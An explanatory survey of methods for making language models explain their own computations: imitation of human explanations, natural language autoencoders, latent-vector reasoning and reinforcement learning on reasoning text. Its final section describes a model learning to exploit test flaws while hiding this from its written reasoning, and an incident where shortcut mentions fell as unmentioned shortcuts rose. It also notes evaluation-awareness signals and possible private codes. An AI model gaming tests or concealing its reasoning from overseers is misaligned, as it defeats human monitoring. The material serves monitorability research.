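Imitation avoids the sampling problem because the training data supplies the words. At each position, the model receives the earlier words of the given explanation and assigns a probability to the next one. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next word, and its gradient can be computed exactly. If that probability rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the loss falls from 1.61 to 0.69. The model draws words at random only after training, when it writes its own explanations.

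Camburu collected the data for this approach, e-SNLI, which contains about 570,000 pairs of sentences with human explanations. For the pair "A man in an orange vest leans over a pickup truck" and "A man is touching a truck", the explanation is that leaning over the truck implies touching it. The 6,325 annotators had to highlight the words that mattered, then use at least half of them in the explanation. Camburu also found that 11% of the explanations merely fitted the two sentences into a stock phrase, and had those rewritten.

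Researchers asked for explanations partly because models can get labels right for the wrong reasons. An earlier model that received only the second sentence of each pair predicted 67% of the labels correctly, because words such as "nobody" and "sleeping" usually signal a contradiction. Camburu found that producing correct explanations from such clues is much harder for a model than producing correct labels.

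A correct explanation gives a good argument for the label, but it may be unfaithful to the model's computation. The human annotators knew nothing about that computation, so a model cannot learn to report it by imitating them. Camburu also tested whether a leading model trained on e-SNLI would contradict itself. The first sentence of each pair describes an image, and Camburu kept that sentence while searching for a different second sentence that would make the model contradict its earlier explanation. The model could explain one pair with a statement like "There is a dog in the image" and another pair about the same image with "There is no dog in the image". At least one of these must be false, so either the explanations misreport the model's reasoning or the reasoning is itself flawed.

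Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, keep the imitation but replace the human explanations with the results of experiments on the model. They trained explainer models on answers to three kinds of question about a target model:

- What kind of text activates a given internal feature? An answer might be "city names".
- How would the output change if part of the internal state came from a different sentence? For "Paris is the capital of", inserting part of the state from "Rome is the capital of" might change the answer from France to Italy.
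- How would the answer to a multiple-choice question change without a hint such as "Hint: B"?

The first kind has no single right answer, so Li and colleagues compared answers with descriptions from an automatic labelling method. For Llama-3.1-8B, a trained copy of the model scored 76 out of 100 for agreement with these descriptions. Copying the description of the most similar feature in the training data scored 59, and the untrained model scored 40.

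A trained copy of Qwen3-8B predicted the exact result of changing the target Qwen3-8B's internal state in 64% of cases and of removing the hint in 83%. A trained Llama-3.1-8B reached 54% and 58% on the same target, and an untrained Qwen3-8B reached only 5% and 9%. The untrained model predicted that removing the hint would change the answer in just 8.6% of cases, although about half the answers in the data did change. A model that relies on a hint may therefore not say so when asked, unless it has been trained in this way.

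Li and colleagues interpret the results as evidence that models have privileged access to their own workings. But the explainer's similarity to the target seems to matter more than whether they are the same model. Llama-3-8B, an earlier relative of Llama-3.1-8B, described that model's features as well as a copy of the model did, while the much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse at describing whole internal states. In the hint test, the explainer is also nearly the same model as the target and receives the full question, so it might predict the hint's effect correctly by working out the answer with and without the hint. That prediction would be useful, but it would not be a report of how the target had used the hint.

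Li and colleagues kept the target model fixed and trained a modified copy of it to explain the original, so the explanations are strictly post-hoc. Training both together would create a new problem, because every update would change the computation that the training explanations described. The explainer is also limited to questions that an existing experiment or labelling method can answer, because those supply the text it learns to imitate.

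### Rewarding text that the model writes itself

Reinforcement learning lets a model write its own text and rewards the result, so nobody has to supply explanations. Current reasoning models learn their chains of thought largely this way. In the version that Fan and colleagues describe, the model makes several attempts at a problem and a program checks the answers. If six of eight attempts are right, the average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives each correct attempt a weight of +0.58 and each wrong one a weight of −1.73. Training then makes every word of the correct attempts more likely and every word of the wrong ones less likely.

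Every word in an attempt gets the same weight, so if the answer is right, training reinforces a false or irrelevant step as much as the decisive one. Because the reward depends only on the answer, it favours text that helps the model reach the right answer. This gives the text a real role in the prediction but does not require it to mention everything that influenced the answer.

Another approach rewards text for how much information it preserves. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe a system from the AI company Anthropic that puts a language model's internal state into words. The state at one layer and one word is a long list of numbers, h. A first copy of the model, the verbaliser, turns h into a few short paragraphs, z. A second copy, the reconstructor, receives only the text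 and tries to recover the numbers. The loss is the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstruction.

The two copies learn in different ways because one passes text to the other. The reconstructor receives a finished text, so it can be trained with an ordinary gradient. The verbaliser gets no gradient back through the text, so it learns by reinforcement, with the negative of the loss as its reward. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gives the reward as −2(1 − cos θ), where θ is the angle between the original and the reconstruction. The reward is 0 for a perfect match, −2 for a right angle and −4 for the opposite direction.

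Two untrained copies produced nonsense, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both on summaries of the preceding text written by another model. After this stage, the reconstructions accounted for 30% to 40% of the variance in the internal states. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 60% and 80% in three Claude models. A penalty for moving too far from the verbaliser's initial way of writing helped keep the descriptions readable, since the reconstruction loss does not require ordinary English.

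These descriptions are also post hoc, since the model under study never takes them as input. But the design tests whether sentences can convey a network's internal information, and how accurate a reward can make them.

### What a good reconstruction establishes

The most obvious danger is that the two copies develop a private code, in which word order or an odd choice of synonym carries the information. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, and the effect did not grow during training. The information therefore seems to lie mostly in the ordinary meaning of the words.

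The descriptions still contain many false statements. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were more reliable than details, and statements that recurred at neighbouring words were more likely to be true. Removing a true statement usually damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to tell whether an individual statement was true. The rate of false statements stayed about the same as training improved the reconstructions.

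Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that because of the training goal, a text can contain enough information to identify an internal state and still wrongly describe what that state does. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) adds that training compares each reconstruction with one target state, never with a set of alternatives, so an explanation does not have to rule out other accounts of the same state.

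Experiments on the model can provide some of the missing evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 had to finish a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the description of its internal state at the end of that line suggested that it was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, reconstructed an internal state from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's actual state. When the added difference was strong enough, this worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

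They also used descriptions to look for signs that the model suspected it was taking a test. Such signs appeared in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model's own text never mentioned a test. The signs appeared more often when the researchers strengthened the model's internal representation of being tested, and tended to appear less often when they made the tasks more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from normal use, but object that it might represent artificial wording or a typical test format rather than a belief about being tested. A state that represented wording or format would respond to the same changes.

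Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that better reconstruction can make the text less useful. They trained autoencoders on Qwen3-8B for 500 steps and tested whether the descriptions revealed facts about the model's processing. All the scores improved in the first 100 steps. After that, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at showing which technique the model might have used on a mathematics problem and the period in which a book was written. This may be because repeating the original text would allow a good reconstruction without describing the model's processing. As training continues, details that help the reconstructor may replace those that would help a person.

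False statements are a separate problem. To reduce them, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for statements that another language model judged true and a penalty for those it judged false. Fifty more training steps with this reward substantially increased the share of accurate statements, and the only clear loss was some sensitivity to concepts artificially inserted into the model. When they used the same reward throughout a long training run, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges. Vague statements are less likely to be false, so the model can also increase this reward by giving less informative descriptions.

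The descriptions can still reveal information missing from the model's direct answers. Qwen3-8B usually predicted a blogger's age group, a book's period or a writer's native language more accurately from descriptions of its own internal states than from the original text.

### Reasoning with vectors instead of words

The most direct way to restore the gradient is to have the model reason without writing words. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called Coconut that does this. A language model normally turns its final internal vector into word probabilities, draws a word and feeds that word back in for the next step. Coconut feeds the vector itself back in instead. Each step is then a smooth function of the one before, so the loss on the answer has an exact gradient through the whole chain of reasoning.

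Hao and colleagues used written solutions to teach a model to reason in vectors. They gradually replaced the written steps with vectors, starting from the beginning of each solution. Trained this way, a small GPT-2 model solved 34.1% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 42.9% with written reasoning and 16.5% with no reasoning steps. When the researchers used vectors from the start, the model solved only 14.4%. The gradient was just as complete, but training on the final answer alone lacked the guidance that the written steps had supplied.

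The model scored 97.0% with vectors and 77.5% with words on ProsQA, a set of logic problems that require a search through many connected statements. A vector can represent several possible next steps at once, while a sampled word commits the model to one. Hao and colleagues argue that this lets the model explore further before choosing.

A later method, CODI, matched the accuracy of written reasoning on the school problems with a model of the same size. Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained one network to solve each problem both in words and in vectors, and made its internal states just before the two answers more alike. Here too, training used written reasoning, but the finished model did not need to write any.

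The reader gets no explanation from these vectors unless someone decodes them. Hao and colleagues applied the model's output layer to a vector to see which words received high probability. For a problem that required 3 × 3 × 60, these words included "180" and "9" for the first vector, both possible intermediate results. Shen and colleagues also found correct intermediate results among the top-ranked words for most problems, though less often when the solution took more steps.

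Such decoding works best when the researcher already knows which intermediate results to expect. It also reduces a vector of hundreds of numbers to a few words, and the information they leave out still affects the answer. The decoded words are therefore a partial, post-hoc explanation of the computation. In this case, removing the discrete step caused the loss of the readable explanation, because that step had forced the reasoning into words.

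### Training pressure without a gradient through the text

A reward can change what a model writes even though the words are discrete and no derivative passes through them. Suppose a model is learning to write programs and can try to pass the tests either by solving the problem, which works 30% of the time, or by exploiting a flaw in the tests, which always works. A pass earns 1 point, and a program loses half a point if the written reasoning mentions exploiting a flaw. Trying to solve the problem then earns 0.3 points on average, while exploiting the flaw earns 0.5 points if the reasoning mentions it and 1 point if it doesn't. Training therefore favours exploiting the flaw without mentioning it.

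*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) reports a case at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The model's open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes further details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any released model. The 61% refers to how often words associated with shortcuts appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, signs of shortcuts in the solutions increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew at the same rate, for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. The number it did mention would have fallen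 only from 89 to 80, much less than the drop in shortcut-related words suggests.

Google also examined a comparable run in which the grader had no access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant throughout training in that run, which supports the view that the penalty on the text caused the decline. Dragan and Popa give the incident as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.
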